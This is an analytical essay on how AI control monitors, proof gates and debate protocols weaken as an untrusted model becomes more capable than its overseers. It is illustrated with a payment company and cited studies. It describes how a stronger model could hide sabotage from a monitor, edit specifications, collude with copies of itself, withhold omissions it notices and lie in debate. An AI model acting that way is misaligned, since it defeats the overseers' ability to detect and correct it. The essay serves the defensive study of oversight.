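Changes to the specification need the same care. If the model can edit the four rules and only a monitor watches for edits, the proof is no more reliable than that monitor. In the farm, reviewing agents also help approve specifications, and since nearly all of them run the same model, they may overlook the same omission. The company can protect the rules from tampering by keeping them on a computer the model cannot write to and letting only its engineers change them.

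## How each scheme fares as models outgrow their overseers

All the figures so far for the payment company describe one untrusted model, one monitor and one team of engineers. The company will probably replace the model with a stronger one within months. Its engineers will stay much the same, and it can upgrade its trusted monitor only when it finds a stronger model it has reason to trust. The capability gap between the model and its overseers therefore widens, and the amount of work to oversee grows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that the volume of work could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75% of the companies' new code.

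### What a fixed monitor misses

A monitor can recognise sabotage only if it can work out what a change does and why that would be harmful. A stronger model can write code whose effect takes more steps to work out than the monitor can follow, or depends on facts the monitor lacks. The model's honest work also becomes harder to follow, so strange-looking code is no longer much of a warning sign. As a result, the monitor's scores for honest and harmful changes move closer together.

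A simple model shows how fast the catch rate can fall. Let the scores of honest changes follow a bell curve, and let the scores of bad changes follow the same curve shifted up by d standard deviations. Auditing the top 1% of changes means auditing scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. The catch rate is then

r = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The 60% catch rate used so far corresponds to d = 2.58. If a stronger model reduces d to 1.58, r falls to 23%. At d = 0.58 it is only 4%, not much better than the 1% that random audits would achieve.

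The catch rate falls as the model makes more changes, even if it gets no better at hiding sabotage. If the new model makes 100,000 changes a month and the engineers can still audit only 100, they see only the top 0.1%. With d still at 2.58, r falls from 60% to about 30%.

The company could use a stronger monitor, but the best reason to trust the old one was that it was weak, and a copy of the new model might collude with the original. The monitor could also read the untrusted model's written reasoning as it works. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for UK AISI, finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

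### Testers who are weaker than the model

The company may not notice that its catch rate has fallen, because its testers may not find the methods a stronger model would use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a test depends on how well it distinguishes a safe model from an unsafe one.

Say the company wants to know whether any method of sabotage gets past its defences undetected. If one exists, each attempt by a tester has some probability e of finding it. After n attempts without success, the evidence favours "no such method exists" by a factor of

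1/(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, 300 failed attempts give a factor of about 20, which is fairly strong evidence. If e is one in 10,000, 300 failed attempts give a factor of 1.03, and the company would need about 30,000 to reach 20. Kaur finds that this kind of limit also applies to automated testing and to testers who adapt as they go.

As the gap between the model and its overseers widens, e falls, because more of the methods that matter would occur only to the stronger model. The measured catch rate could stay at 60% while the real one falls to 23%. Restrictions on access hold up better, since they don't depend on anyone recognising sabotage.

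### Checking a stronger model's proofs

A kernel does the same work whoever wrote the proof. If a proof has N steps and the average step takes time c, checking takes about cN. A more capable prover may reduce this time by finding a shorter proof. The fastest kernels needed only minutes to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no person could have checked by reading. If a model submitted a proof too long to check, the gate would reject it.

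Moon and Varshney compare their verified software to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. Just as the rods work whatever the rest of the reactor is doing, the software enforces its limits however capable the model is.

A stronger model can still look for bugs in the gate, as the kernel faults of 2026 showed. But defenders can use strong models too. Suppose a kernel has a fault that the adversary would find with probability a, and k defenders search first, each with probability s of finding it. If their searches are independent, the adversary finds a fault that all of them missed with probability

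a(1 − s)ᵏ

With ten defenders as able as the adversary, and a and s both 0.5, this is about 0.05%. If the adversary is so far ahead that s is only 0.01, this rises to 45%. The relevant capability gap is therefore between the adversary and the best models anyone uses to search for bugs. Treating the defenders as independent is also optimistic, because several may be running the same model.

Proof kernels have an advantage because a single bug report from any user lets the developers repair the kernel for everyone. Even an untrusted model can help find bugs, since the developers can confirm a proof of False without trusting the model that found it. These repairs accumulate, so the kernel may become harder to break even as models improve.

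### Specifications that people must understand

Specifications don't benefit from accumulated repairs in the same way, because every new product needs new specifications. In Philipp's verification farm, the specifications and their copies came to about 5,100 lines, compared with 132,000 lines of agents' work. At the same ratio, a system 100 times as large would have 510,000 lines of specifications. A person might still be able to review the payment company's four rules, but not that many lines.

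As models get stronger, specifications will probably fail before kernels do, because people still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want. Stronger models can help by drafting specifications, testing them and suggesting missing requirements. But a model that understands payment systems better than the engineers do is more likely to notice what they left out, and an adversarial one would not tell them.

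One way to slow this down is to check whether people understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI research, in which independent auditors choose an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who used OpenAI's models to find kernel faults: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Engineers can safely ignore most of the code behind a proof gate, so the payment company could reserve such audits for the specification and ask its engineers to explain what each rule permits.

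### When one debater is stronger

In theory, debaters can be far more capable than the judge, because the judge decides only the small claim at the end of the debate. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2019 argument that debate amplifies a judge's ability only if that ability is already above a certain threshold.

A gap in ability between the debaters is more dangerous. Irving and colleagues warned that if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute. In the prime-counting debate, suppose Bob can't count primes and Alice makes only one half of each count false. Bob then has to guess which half to dispute, however able the judge is. For the numbers below 16, he needs four correct guesses in a row, a chance of one in 16. For all the 64-bit numbers, he needs 64, a chance of about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

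Later protocols depend on Bob's strength to different degrees. If Alice writes out every step, Bob can beat a liar with unlimited computing power, provided he can redo the original work. Prover-estimator debate asks more of him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the debaters' computing power relative to each other, and their theorem allows Bob more than Alice. For q sub-claims at each level, the allowance includes a factor of

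q × 2³ᑫ

Going from two sub-claims to five makes this factor 1,280 times larger. The factor is an upper bound, so Bob may need much less, but the theorem does not guarantee that a Bob weaker than Alice can win. An honest Alice can win against a Bob of any size if she knows the answers and has a stable argument.

Li and colleagues' protocol is the least affected by a stronger Alice. Bob only calculates weights and picks sub-claims at random, so her skill at hiding a lie doesn't reduce his chance of reaching it. The drawback is that the company has to repeat the debate.

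The usual way to match the debaters is to give them the same weights. However, this doesn't guarantee that they are as good at exposing lies as at lying, and two copies may find it easier to collude. Using another developer's model as Bob, the critic, makes collusion harder, but one debater will then probably be stronger. If the company can safely reject an answer, it should give the stronger model Bob's job. That model may block true answers if it is dishonest, but a critic that is too weak lets false answers through even when it is honest.

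### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested models of different abilities in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. The Guard's task is to identify a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a fault hidden in a program, or prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story. Each model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini in every game. The ratings work as in chess, so a Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

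1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the Guard and the Houdini start level, and the Houdini then gains 400 points while the Guard gains none, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, as a measure of general ability. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed about 66% of the time.

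For a target 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the best chain had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for hidden faults and 9.4% in the escape story. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The trends are more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better on a set of questions about common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them. In the search for hidden faults, the overseen side gained more from extra ability than the overseer did, but mainly because weaker models often failed to produce a working fault.

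These numbers are weak evidence about today's models, because the researchers used models from 2025 or earlier and instructed them to act as adversaries. The method may remain useful after the results are out of date. It also highlights that oversight has to succeed again with each new system. If the chance of failure is 5% each time, the chance of no failures drops below half after 14 systems.

In a later study, the capability gap between debater and judge poorly predicted how much debate helped. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one copy of a stronger model propose a solution and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows the gain over a version in which only the proposer argued, in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and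 incorrect solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
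| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap in ability, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped only the third. A simpler prompt reduced the third pair's gain to 7.3 points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. It helped mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions, the error that matters most for safety. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the critics had a reason to hold back.

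In one part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 over claims about little-known technologies. They chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong claim half the time, accuracy ended at about 50%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but half of it only brought the judges up to the level of guessing. With roughly 100 people in each group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

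Debate's effect on model judges varied widely. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges did. Carro and colleagues chose judges that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks, which roughly measure the gap in ability.

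No experiment can yet reproduce the gap in ability between people and a far more capable model. Many earlier studies imitated it by hiding a text from the judge, which doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one of these studies, found that judges became more accurate when skilled humans replaced weak AI debaters, but less accurate when a skilled single adviser replaced a weak one. This supports debate, but the paper warns that a dishonest debater may have winning strategies that the human debaters didn't discover.

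### Which tasks each scheme covers

A wider gap also changes which tasks the company can safely delegate. Under control, it can set a limit B on the expected loss from one attempt at sabotage. It can then accept any task on which a bad output would do at most

B/(1 − r)

of damage. With B at $5,000 and r at 60%, this is $12,500. It falls to about $6,500 when r is 23% and to $5,200 when r is 4%. It never falls below $5,000, because the company would accept tasks up to that amount without any monitor. Control can therefore still cover a great many small tasks when the gap is wide, but mostly because the company has limited what each one can damage.

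A proof gate limits damage however capable the model is, provided the specification is complete and the gate works. Stronger models can also write proofs about larger programs, which lets the gate cover those programs too. But they can't turn truthfulness or good judgement into a formal property.

Debate covers some of the work in between. It suits questions that the debaters can divide into claims a person can judge, with enough separate evidence that no single claim decides the answer. The single-prover method of Chen and colleagues removes the problem of unequal debaters but mainly covers computations whose result holds even when some answers are wrong. Debate is also the least tried of the three in practice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

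For the payment company, the coverage at a wide gap might look like this:

| Task | Proof gate | Debate | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer function | Yes, if the rules are complete | Poor fit, because every step is essential | No, because one error can cost too much |
| Whether most published studies support a fraud rule | No specification | Yes, if the majority is large | Only if a wrong answer is cheap |
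| Advice on a loan | Fragments, such as the fees | Perhaps, if people can judge each part | Small loans only |
| A fraud pattern that only the model has noticed | No specification | Doubtful, because people may have nothing they can check | Only with a limit on the payments it affects |
| Layout of a report | Seldom worth the effort | Seldom worth the effort | Yes |

Some work fits none of the three schemes. A company's plan for moving all its customers' accounts to a new bank could do enormous damage, has no complete specification and may depend on judgements that people can't check one at a time. The company can give the model the parts that fit a scheme, such as writing the program that copies the balances. People would have to write the rest themselves, even if the model were much better at it.
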